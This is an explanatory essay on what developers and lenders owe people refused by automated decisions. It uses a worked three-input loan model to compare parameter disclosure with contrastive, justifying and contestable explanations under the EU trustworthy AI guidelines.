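# Explaining AI decisions: what the ethical requirement asks of developers, and whether disclosing parameters is enough

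## Automated decisions, parameters and the demand for reasons

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that rests mainly on a computer system's output. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to rank job applicants, and public offices use them to flag benefit claims for review. The affected person often sees only the result. Many ethical codes for artificial intelligence (AI) hold that she should also be able to learn the basis for the decision. Transparency is the most common principle in such codes. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an article about a draft engineering standard, cites a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. There is much less agreement about what an organisation must disclose to satisfy the principle.

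The definition includes the words "rests mainly on" because a human often formally makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for consumers and supplies them to banks, which then decide whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that such a score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law insofar as the banks give it a determining role in granting credit, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). On that reasoning, a loan officer's signature does not by itself make the decision a human one.

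The SCHUFA case also shows that more than one organisation can be involved in a refusal. The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both developer and deployer.

### A small loan model

At the centre of such a system sits a model, a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case into an output. The facts are the model's inputs. Its parameters, also known as weights, are the numbers inside the model that fix how much each input counts and in which direction. An invented loan model with three inputs is enough to show how the parts fit together. For each applicant it computes

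z = 0.05 × income − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

with income in thousands of euros. Models of this type usually have an intercept as well, a fixed amount that they add for everybody; here the intercept is 0. Since z can be any number at all, a second step squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

where e is the constant 2.718. At z = 0 the probability is exactly one half, and it climbs towards 1 as z grows. This probability is the applicant's score.

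Nobody at the lender needs to have chosen the three weights. *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, describes the usual method, supervised machine learning, in which a system learns the structure of labelled examples and uses it to predict the labels of new cases. For a loan model, each example is a past borrower and the label is "repaid" or "defaulted". Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program computes a probability of repayment, p, for every past borrower and adds up a penalty for its mistakes, commonly −ln(p) for a borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − p) for one who defaulted. A borrower with a p of 0.69 adds 0.37 to the total if he repaid and 1.17 if he defaulted. The program then shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the total, and repeats this until further shifts stop helping. The −0.9 for a missed payment would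 be the value left at the end because it fitted the past borrowers well, and nobody would have had to write down a reason for it.

To turn the probability into a decision, the lender needs a threshold, and here it grants the loan at 0.80 or more. A probability of at least 0.80 requires e^−z to be at most 0.25, so z must be at least ln 4, or about 1.386. The lender, not the training process, sets the threshold, normally on financial grounds. For instance, if a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs four, the lender breaks even at 0.80, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4.

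Now an applicant comes along with an income of 30,000 euros, one missed payment and two years at her address.

| Input | Her value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Years at address | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.8 |

With z = 0.8, e^−z is about 0.449, and 1 / 1.449 gives a probability of 0.69. That is below the lender's threshold of 0.80, so the lender refuses her the loan. A lender with the same three weights and a threshold of 0.65 would have granted it. The refusal therefore depends on at least two things, the weights, which came from old data, and the threshold, which somebody in the company chose.

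### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency, interpretability and explainability are easily confused. Transparency concerns what the developer or deployer discloses. Interpretability concerns whether a person can follow the model from input to output. Explainability concerns whether anyone can give reasons for a particular decision.

Interpretability, transparency and explanation can easily occur separately. If a lender keeps its loan formula secret, the model is still interpretable, since anyone who saw the formula could follow it, but it isn't transparent. A company that publishes all the weights of a model with millions of them is very transparent, but no reader can follow the model. A lender could also write "we refused you because of a missed payment" while keeping the formula secret, or publish the formula without ever giving anyone a reason. Parameter disclosure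 is a form of transparency that means telling the public, a regulator or the affected person which inputs a model uses and what its parameters are. Whether it also provides interpretability and explanation depends on the model and the reader.

*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) uses a taxonomy from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton that divides interpretability into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can mentally follow each step of the decision, and decomposable if each component makes intuitive sense on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its learning procedure works. The loan model does well on all three because the sum takes three multiplications, each weight belongs to one familiar fact, and statisticians have understood this way of fitting weights for decades. If the lender replaced "years at address" with a score bought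 from a data broker, the applicant could still do the sum on paper, but she would no longer know what one of its terms stood for.

Policy documents define interpretability and explainability inconsistently, so readers should check the definitions first. *Transparent AI* (2025), a Canadian white paper, uses interpretability for the question of how a model functions internally and explainability for the question of why it made a particular decision, which is close to the distinction above. *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards agency NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, does nearly the reverse. It links transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" and interpretability to "why". A supplier who promises an "interpretable" system could therefore mean a model that a customer can follow step by step, or one that comes with an account of what its outputs mean.

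Definitions also differ over who must be able to understand the explanation. In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a lower bar, under which a system is explainable if it supplies reasons that at least experts in the relevant field can understand. The difference matters to the refused applicant, because under the second definition the lender could satisfy the requirement with an explanation that only a credit analyst would understand.

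The draft standard also requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the decision, a condition that many definitions leave out. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) supports such a condition on the grounds that some explanations of AI outputs satisfy their recipients without having any basis in the system's actual decision process. For example, if the lender told the applicant that her income was too low, she might well find that plausible. But income made the largest positive contribution to her score, and with a clean payment record she would have got the loan on the same income.

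### Why a decision can be opaque

Several kinds of obstacle can prevent an affected person from finding out how a decision was made, and they call for different remedies. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) gives the standard list of three sources of opacity: intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

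After a bank refused her a loan, the applicant in the SCHUFA case asked the agency how it had arrived at her score. According to *The Schufa ruling* (MediaLaws), SCHUFA gave her general information about the data used in its scoring but treated the rest as secret, including the variables that had influenced her own score. Companies usually defend such secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy the system and that applicants would use what they learned to get results they do not merit. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine both arguments in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They think regulators should not accept them at face value because, although the worries can be genuine, they are also convenient for a company with a bad model.

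Technical illiteracy would remain a barrier even if the lender disclosed everything. The loan formula is about as simple as a scoring model gets, but it still contains an exponential function, which many applicants have not seen since school, if at all. A plain-language explanation would help, either from the lender or from an adviser who works for the applicant.

Suppose the lender replaces its three-input formula with a modest neural network, a model that passes its inputs through successive layers of intermediate sums. With 100 inputs and two layers of 100 intermediate values each, the network has 20,301 parameters. It is hard to follow partly because of its size and partly because each intermediate value mixes all 100 inputs, and the next layer mixes those mixtures. As a result, no single parameter has the role that −0.9 has in the loan formula. Even an expert who could see every parameter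 could not find a single weight for missed payments. A model is opaque if a person cannot follow how it works even when all its parameters are visible.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that this last kind of opacity, like secrecy, involves a choice, because the decision-maker picks the algorithm and so controls how much technical opacity there is to begin with. They add that outsiders can learn a good deal even about an inscrutable model if they know what its makers built it to achieve and which data they trained it on. This seems right for oversight of the whole system, but it is less clear that a description of the training data would do much for an individual who has been refused.

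Burrell's list sorts the obstacles by cause, but they can also be sorted by who lacks the knowledge. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls opacity "shallow" when the affected person does not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out, and "standard" when the institution's own analysts do not know either. Opacity is "deep" only when even experts who make their best efforts cannot remove it. The refused applicant faces shallow opacity, because the lender has the three weights and could print them on the letter.

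Many real deployers are worse placed because they bought the system from someone else. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2026, and about 100 completed the full questionnaire. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems the firms rated as most important. Only 24% of the firms said they understood those third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. The sample is small, the answers are self-reported, and the figures cover financial AI in general, not just lending. Still, a company that does not understand its own system cannot explain a refusal to a customer, even if it wants to.

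### What the applicant should be told

The lender could send her the bare result, or her score of 0.69 next to the threshold of 0.80. It could name the missed payment as the decisive fact, or describe how it tested the model and who is responsible for it. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides explanations like these into process-based ones, which cover how an organisation governs its system across design and deployment, and outcome-based ones, which cover what happened in a particular case. The ICO lists six types of explanation, including the reasons for the decision in accessible, non-technical language, the data that went into it, and who is responsible for it and whom to contact for a human review.

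The lender's most generous-looking offer would be to give her the formula, the threshold and the three facts it holds about her. This is full parameter disclosure, and it is useful with so small a model because she could redo the calculation herself. If the missed payment turned out to be a clerical error, she could show that her z should have been 1.7 and her probability 0.85, and that the lender should have granted the loan.

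She might also read the sheet, find every figure correct, and still feel that nobody had answered her. Müller discusses an almost identical case, a rejected credit card application, and argues that a person who asks "why?" wants a justification in terms of reasons, not just a causal account. The formula gives one missed payment as much weight as 18,000 euros of income, since 0.9 divided by 0.05 is 18. She can calculate that ratio from the sheet, but she cannot learn from it why the ratio should be 18, whether it is fair to people like her, or what grounds the lender would accept for reconsidering her case.

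Lawmakers and ethics bodies have given different answers to how much explanation a loan applicant can demand, including in the EU's guidelines and China's disclosure rules. Developers have an interest in a requirement they can meet by publishing a list of numbers. Would it be enough for the lender to give the applicant the formula and her data?

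## Why an explanation is owed, and what makes one satisfactory

Whether the formula and the applicant's data would be enough depends on why the lender owes her an explanation. Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five reasons. People often treat them as the same because each leads to a demand for "an explanation", but a letter that satisfies one can be useless for another.

### Five grounds

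The simplest reason to owe someone an explanation is respect. A person who can understand and weigh reasons has a claim to hear them when someone else decides something important about her, even if she can't do anything with them. Müller traces the worry about opaque systems to the ordinary practice of justifying decisions to other people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, allow that transparency can be valuable in itself as well as a means of overturning decisions. Respect requires a reason that the decision-maker really acted on and is prepared to defend, which neither a list of weights nor a kind lie provides. Taken alone, though, this argument would require explanations in too many cases. People turn down flatmates and business partners without giving reasons, and few would call that disrespectful. Müller observes that people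 expect more justification when the stakes are higher, which seems right, but someone still has to say which decisions are important enough. A household loan probably is, while a personalised advertisement probably isn't.

Another reason to explain a refusal is that the lender's records or model may be wrong. Zerilli and colleagues point out that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. (The CJEU relied on the same connection in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment on credit checks.) To appeal, the applicant needs to know what facts the lender holds about her, how they affected the decision, and who has the authority to change it. The lender should welcome such appeals too, because it loses money whenever it refuses a good borrower. It owes an explanation to everyone it refuses, because an applicant can't tell whether her refusal was a mistake until she has seen the explanation.

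Even if the refusal was correct, she may want to know how to get a different answer next time, which researchers call recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats recourse and contestation as counterparts. In recourse she accepts the decision and tries to change her situation, while in contestation she maintains that the decision was wrong. Recourse calls for a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, preferably something she can alter. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved him if he were 50 or younger. He can't change his age, but he might be able to act on advice to cancel some credit cards.

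With the missed payment on her record, the loan applicant would have needed an income of about 41,730 euros, or nearly eight years at her address, to pass. Whether she can plan around either figure depends on matters outside the formula, such as how long the lender keeps a missed payment on file and whether it will use the same threshold next year. Applicants can also plan better if the lender publishes its rules before they apply, because an explanation that arrives with the refusal is too late for someone who would have waited for a pay rise. Freiesleben and colleagues add a condition that matters to lenders, which is that good recourse changes whether the applicant will repay as well as whether she passes. Six more years in the same flat would raise her score but might not make her more likely to repay.

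The fourth ground is that an organisation that can refuse people credit, housing or benefits has power over them and should have to answer for how it uses that power. Müller treats shallow opacity, where the bank could find out the reasons but doesn't share them, as an instrument of power. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families and officials deferred to the computer's results. An explanation that serves this ground covers who set the threshold at 0.80 and why, who tested the system and on which people, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. It has little to do with the applicant's own three facts, and much of it could go to a regulator or a court instead of to her. The ground is strongest for public offices, because nobody can take a benefit claim to a competitor. A private lender can reply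 that the applicant is free to try another bank, but that reply is much weaker if the other bank buys its scores from the same agency.

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from informed consent, which they divide into four parts: the person consenting, the company, what the company will do to her, and the explanation she is given of it. The traditional defence of informed consent appeals to autonomy and requires her to know in advance what she is agreeing to. With machine learning she often can't, because the company itself doesn't know which of her data the system will use or what it will infer from them. So her consent at sign-up is incomplete. Kim and Routledge argue that an assurance of trust completes it. She can reasonably trust the company only if she has evidence that it will answer for what it does later,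 and its readiness to explain itself afterwards provides that evidence.

They derive two rights from this. A person whom the company has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation, which must identify who is responsible and is part of any genuine apology. Anyone whose data the company uses, even if unharmed, can demand an updating explanation of how it has collected and used that data, because trust should change with the evidence. They compare this to the case of a patient whose tissue a surgeon has removed. If a researcher later wants to use the tissue, the patient's consent to the operation doesn't cover that use, and she should be able to refuse.

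This argument fits a social network better than the loan. A lender with three fixed weights could explain its formula in full before she applies, so a later explanation would add little unless the lender retrains the model or passes her data on. Kim and Routledge also concede that where consent is unnecessary, the right to an explanation loses much of its justification. This concession is serious because a benefit claimant rarely has a real choice about consenting, yet the benefits office surely owes her an explanation at least as much as Facebook owes one to its users. In their premises, they treat readiness to explain as a unique assurance of trust, but they later call it a fitting sign that is perhaps not the only one. Independent audits or guaranteed compensation could presumably provide some of the same assurance. They have a good reply about compensation, which is that without an explanation,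 a victim can hardly identify what the company has to put right.

None of the five grounds mentions parameters. Muralidharan and Savulescu make a similar point about AI ethics guidelines in general. Writers who want an algorithm's inner workings open to scrutiny usually appeal to fairness, trustworthiness, contestability and planning, but Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that something other than this openness serves those goals better.

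### What people want when they ask why

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and identified four findings that he thought most of his colleagues didn't know.

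Most importantly, explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another they had expected, which Miller calls the foil, and they often leave the foil unstated. "Why did you refuse me?" could have at least three foils, and each needs its own answer.

- She may mean "instead of granting the loan", and the answer is the missed payment, since without it she would have passed.
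- She may mean "when you lent to my neighbour, who earns the same and moved in when I did". The answer is again the missed payment, provided that the neighbour has none.
- She may mean "when you lent to me last year". Suppose that last year she had the same income, the same missed payment and one year at her address, and that the lender's threshold was 0.65. Her score was then 0.67 and she got the loan. This year her score is slightly higher, and the lender has refused her because it raised the threshold to 0.80.

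In the last case, no fact about her explains the difference, and a letter citing the missed payment would leave her baffled. Miller sees the foil as both a difficulty and an opportunity. When the applicant reveals what she expected, she shows which part of the decision she doesn't understand, so the lender needs to explain only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the result.

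Explanations are also selective. People rarely want the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes from very many, though biases influence their choice. A lender therefore has to choose which causes to report, and a mechanical rule for choosing can go wrong. Kim and Routledge consider a scoring model that, like the loan formula, adds up weighted inputs. They reject an exhaustive list of parameters as uninformative when a model has thousands of them. To explain a specific decision, they suggest multiplying each parameter by the applicant's own value and reporting the five or ten largest results. Taken literally, that rule would put income at the top of the applicant's letter, with a contribution of 1.5, even though income was the main thing in her favour. The rule works better if the lender compares her with a foil, in this case someone it would have accepted.

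Miller's third finding is that probabilities persuade people less than causes do. The lender could tell her, perhaps accurately, that about 31% of borrowers with her score default. But Miller reports that statistical generalisations leave people unsatisfied unless they are also told what causes the pattern. The lender can tell from the formula what caused her score, but it may not know why people who have missed a payment default more often, because the training process found only that they did.

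Finally, explanations are social. The explainer fits them to what he thinks the listener already believes, and the listener can ask again. On this view, giving a lay reader a chain of causes is not yet explaining, because the reader usually can't interpret it. Zerilli and colleagues, who draw on Miller, add the rules of conversation, roughly that a speaker should say only what he believes, what is necessary and what is relevant. A refusal letter does poorly by these standards, and including a phone number for someone who knows the case may improve it more than adding another page of text.

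Miller's account describes what people ask for and find satisfying in an explanation, but that doesn't settle what a lender owes them. A contrastive, well-chosen and friendly explanation could still be false, and a lender that knows which causes people like to hear about is well placed to mislead them.

### Causes and justifications

Someone who asks "why?" may want a justification as well as a cause, as Müller pointed out about the rejected card application. Under the definition Miller adopts, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. "The missed payment took 0.9 off your total" gives a cause. "We count missed payments because people who have missed one repay us less often, and we may reasonably protect ourselves against that" is an attempt at a justification.

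Górski argues that law needs justifiable AI more than it needs explainable AI, using credit scoring as his example. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the grounds that support it. Nobody expects a judge to disclose the brain activity behind her ruling, but a judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score is in the same position. It should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. If the bank hands over formulas, weights or the raw output of explanation software, he calls the result a "regulatory fiction", because the bank formally complies while the customer learns nothing she can act on.

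His evidence comes partly from earlier studies in which he and his colleagues showed lawyers passages where software had highlighted the fragments that counted most towards an AI system's classification. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. Tax lawyers also found machine-generated explanations quite unlike anything they normally worked with. The studies did not test borrowers on explanations of their scores, but it would be surprising if borrowers did better.

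Górski seems right that causes alone are not enough, but there is a risk that the justification won't match the causes. He suggests that large language models could in principle write justifications from the case file and the technical output, though he warns that they present false information as fact. The comparison with judges is also imperfect. A judge's written reasons matter whatever she was actually thinking, because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are bad. A lender's letter doesn't change its model, which will take 0.9 off the next applicant's total whatever the letter said. So a lender that uses a scoring model has to justify the factors that actually produced the score. It can probably justify counting a missed payment. Years at an address are harder to justify. They affect the score by 0.1 per year, but the lender would have some trouble telling a nurse who moves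 for work why her moves should count against her.

### Explanations that don't help her contest the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation methods mostly don't enable people to contest decisions, though many authors have assumed that they do.

Their argument depends on separating three things: whether the applicant would repay; the true probability of repayment for people with her features, which nobody knows exactly; and the model's estimate of that probability, here 0.69, which the lender computes from whatever features it has on file. A refusal is "epistemically contestable" if the true probability for her true features is above the lender's own threshold. If 85% of people with exactly her true features repay, the lender has broken its own rule by refusing her. A refusal is "normatively contestable" if she would have repaid, because the lender's aim was to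 lend to people who repay. Both standards belong to the lender, so she doesn't have to persuade it to adopt hers when she negotiates.

Now suppose the lender uses an opaque model that also factors in the loan size, and an explanation method indicates that asking for more money would have raised her chances. This seems absurd, and she might think the model has made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct and some further technical conditions hold, the conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere among cases similar to hers. Almost every model is inaccurate somewhere, and this one's estimate for her may still be right. They reach much the same result for counterfactual explanations that conflict with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. Such a conflict can show that the lender decided wrongly about someone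 similar to her, but not that it decided wrongly about her.

They then describe three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reconsider. The simplest is an incorrect input. The lender can stand by its refusal after learning of a clerical error like the one considered earlier only if it doubts its own model. To find such errors, the applicant needs to see her data and try a limited number of alternative inputs. Overruling evidence concerns facts that were not among the model's inputs, such as proof that the payment failed because her bank's systems were down. It should count because a decision should rest on all the available evidence. In practice, this reverses the roles, since the applicant now has to explain to the lender why the new fact changes her chances of repaying.

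Predictive multiplicity, which is less familiar, arises because developers make many arbitrary choices in training a model. Other choices would have produced models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse her and 40 would accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong. If the lender has no reason to prefer the model it used, there was at least a 40% chance that it would use one that misjudges her. "The model has decided" would then be a weak reply, though the disagreement wouldn't prove that she deserves the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure to the people they refuse.

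Their criticism is aimed at the standard technical methods, which is a narrower target than their paper's title suggests. They say that a right to explanation could cover any evidence that helps a person to understand the decision, including the chance to try other inputs. With the three-input formula, there is little difference between explaining the decision and helping the applicant to contest it, because an honest explanation names the missed payment and so tells her which record to check. They also deliberately set aside challenges to the lender's values, so their three kinds of evidence don't help an applicant who accepts every figure but thinks the weight on missed payments is unfair. They acknowledge that training many models and answering everyone's extra evidence could be expensive, but respond that an organisation which can't support contestation should perhaps not automate the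 decision.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that much of this holds machines to a higher standard than people. Human judgements about who will repay a loan depend heavily on impressions that never become conscious beliefs. They quote a researcher who remarked that a well-groomed young applicant stands a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven, dishevelled one. A credit checker who is asked for his reasons will give some, but he may be sincere and still be wrong about what influenced him.

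Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but not one that requires an account of a system's internal workings. A catalogue of Mary's brain states would be useless to someone asking why she stayed in on Saturday. A good answer is that she is saving for a house, and they want algorithmic decisions explained at a comparable level. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation, even if this delays the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that such a rule could keep powerful tools out of the fields with the most to gain from them.

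Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the double standard argument as two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard for two kinds of situation.

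Both premises that Hill identifies are open to doubt. If loan officers don't know why they refuse people, banks may need to ask more of them. A model's opacity is also easier to reduce, because the lender can run the model again without the missed payment and see the score rise to 0.85, but can't repeat a loan officer's decision with the applicant better shaven and everything else the same. Scale matters too, since a weight in a model affects everyone who applies, while one officer's prejudices affect only the applicants he sees.

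These points resolve most of the disagreement. Zerilli and colleagues recommend explanations like "We refused you because of a missed payment", which doesn't describe the model's internal workings. The remaining question is whether such an explanation has to be true. They note that a human explanation can be useful without being true, and people tolerate this in one another because they have no way of checking, but they often can check a model's explanation.

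### Accuracy instead of explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and regulators approve medicines mainly because trials show that they help. The bioethicist Alex John London has argued from cases like this that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation in medical AI. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported a research team's similar warning that holding accurate but inscrutable algorithms to higher standards than less accurate humans may be impractical and even harmful. The magazine's writer added that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being accurate, and that somebody has to supply evidence of their accuracy in fields such as hiring and punishment.

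The argument is strong for a diagnosis. The patient wants what the doctor wants, she benefits directly if the system is accurate, and she can usually decline the treatment. The refused applicant differs from the patient in each respect. The model's accuracy benefits the lender, and perhaps other borrowers through lower interest rates, but it does nothing for her if she is one of its errors. The evidence for the model is also weaker than the evidence from a drug trial. A trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, whereas a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its record can't show whether refusals like hers were correct.

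Accuracy supports some of the five grounds. It helps make the lender's power legitimate, since using a bad model on people is hard to defend however well the lender explains it. It also gives people some reason for trust. Kim and Routledge draw a related comparison between an explanation given to a government body and the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process, which assures patients about things they can't check for themselves. But an applicant can't learn from a good success rate whether her file contains an error or what she could change before she applies again.

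### Reassurance without information

An explanation can also leave people worse off by placating them. Kim and Routledge describe the case of David and Jamie Hansson, who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. David received a credit limit twenty times higher than Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, which ran the card with Apple, stated that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. That statement could be true and still explain nothing, because a model can disadvantage women through other inputs that correlate with gender. Facebook users who clicked to see why they were shown an advertisement could learn that they were on a list an organisation had uploaded on a certain date. Kim and Routledge call this better than nothing, but not specific enough to be meaningful.

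Miller notes that the explainer may want to create trust while the listener wants to understand, and that persuading someone could in some cases matter more than giving the true cause. That might be defensible when a doctor is coaxing a patient into a healthy habit. But a lender gains when refused customers leave without complaint, so the same reasoning would permit it to mislead them. This danger is a reason to set conditions on explanations. It would be a reason to abandon them only if nobody could tell good explanations from bad ones.

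### Four tests and two letters

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, offer a definition that helps in setting such conditions. Something is transparent, they propose, when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to a particular audience and is sufficient for a particular purpose. For a person who has received an automated decision, the purposes are the ones in the grounds above, and they suggest four tests:

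1. Is the explanation true of this decision? This property is called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what in fact produced the output.
2. Can the recipient understand it?
3. Does it show what would have changed the result?
4. Does it allow a challenge on the merits?

The tests apply to what an affected person receives. They don't cover everything that a regulator would need in order to judge whether the lender should be using the model at all. Here are two letters that the lender might send to the applicant:

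> **Letter A.** We assessed your application with an automated system that uses income, payment history and time at your address. We test the system regularly for accuracy. Unfortunately, your score was below the level we require.

> **Letter B.** We refused your application because our records show one missed payment. We would have granted the loan without it, everything else being the same. With the missed payment on record, you would have needed an income of about 41,730 euros instead of 30,000. We count missed payments because past customers with a missed payment repaid their loans less often. If the record is wrong, or there is something we should know about the missed payment, please write to Ms Weber, who can reverse the decision.

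| Test | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| True of this decision? | Yes, but equally true of every refusal | Yes; without the missed payment her score is 0.85 |
| Can she understand it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it show what would have changed the result? | No | Yes, with two alternatives |
| Does it allow a challenge on the merits? | No | Yes, if Ms Weber really can reverse the decision |

Letter A would pass a quick check for false statements or difficult words, which is why the last two tests matter. It is also the more soothing letter, because its sentence about accuracy suggests that someone has taken care but gives her nothing to dispute.

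Letter B has weaknesses too. She can't undo a missed payment or realistically plan on a 39% pay rise, so she would also want to know when the missed payment will stop counting. If she is comparing this decision with last year's loan, the letter doesn't answer her question, because the lender has left out the change in its threshold. The letter also doesn't explain why one missed payment counts as heavily as 18,000 euros of income, though it gives a reason for counting missed payments. If she writes to Ms Weber about that, Ms Weber may only be able to say that the number came from the training data.

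## What the EU guidelines and later EU law ask

The European Union has both voluntary guidelines and binding law on what the lender should tell the refused applicant. The guidelines come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from companies, universities, civil society and public bodies convened by the European Commission in June 2018. The group released the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for consultation that December and the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. More than 350 stakeholders then helped test a prototype checklist, according to the European Commission's web page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group published the revised checklist in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). None of these documents is legally binding.

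### Explicability and transparency

The 2019 guidelines are based on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The group took the word "explicability" from an academic project called AI4People, which used it to cover both making a system intelligible and holding someone accountable for it. Under this principle, organisations should be open about their systems' capabilities and purposes, and decisions should be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The group argues that nobody can properly contest a decision without such information. It gives this error-correction ground for explanation much more attention than the other grounds.

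The group turned its principles into seven requirements, one of which is transparency. It has three parts.

For traceability, the developer should document the data, how people gathered and labelled it, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. For the refused applicant, the lender should be able to recover the three facts it used, the version of the weights in force that day, and the threshold of 0.80. An investigator could then find the source of a wrong decision. The group conceded in its draft that an investigator can't always learn from such records why a system reached a decision, only how the decision came about.

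Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it. The organisation should be able to explain how far the system shapes its decisions, what design choices went into it, and why the organisation uses it. The lender wouldn't explain all of this by handing over its formula, because the applicant still wouldn't know why the lender raised its threshold from 0.65 to 0.80, why it counts years at an address, or whether Ms Weber ever departs from the score.

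Under the guidelines, when a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to the listener's expertise, whether the listener is a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. One loan model therefore needs several explanations. Letter B might suit the applicant, while a regulator would want the weights and the test results. The wording favours the lender, though, because people have to ask for the explanation, and it covers the "decision-making process", which a lender might take to mean the general procedure rather than this applicant's refusal.

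The last part, communication, requires organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to describe its capabilities and limitations, which may include its accuracy.

### Accuracy and opaque models

The group accepted that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and that making it more accurate may make it less explainable. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. The guidelines set out a procedure for handling the trade-off but don't rank one above the other. The organisation identifies the interests at stake, assesses the risks to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and documents its reasons. If it can't find an ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not go ahead with the system in that form. ALTAI repeats most of this passage but leaves out the instruction not to go ahead.

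The guidelines also acknowledge that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced an output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. In these black box cases, other measures "may be required", such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explicability is needed depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. The guidelines contrast a poor shopping recommendation with a decision about releasing someone on parole.

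Suppose the lender replaces its formula with the 20,301-parameter neural network. It keeps a record of every input and model version, lets an outside auditor test the network, and tells applicants how often the network is wrong. These measures would help a regulator a good deal, but the applicant would still get something like Letter A. She wouldn't know that the missed payment had decided her case, so she wouldn't know which record to check.

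A lender can also create its own excuse for not explaining a decision by choosing an opaque model. The group's 2019 prototype checklist partly guarded against this by including a question about whether developers had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the application. ALTAI no longer includes that question. A strict reader could still argue that refusing a loan is serious enough to rule out a model nobody can explain, but the guidelines don't settle the point, since a loan decision is more serious than a shopping recommendation and less serious than a parole decision.

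### What changed after the 2018 draft

The 2018 draft of the EU guidelines had five principles and ten requirements. Its principle of explicability allowed people, alone or in groups, to ask for proof of the "baseline parameters and instructions" behind an AI system's decisions. The final version of the principle does not include this entitlement.

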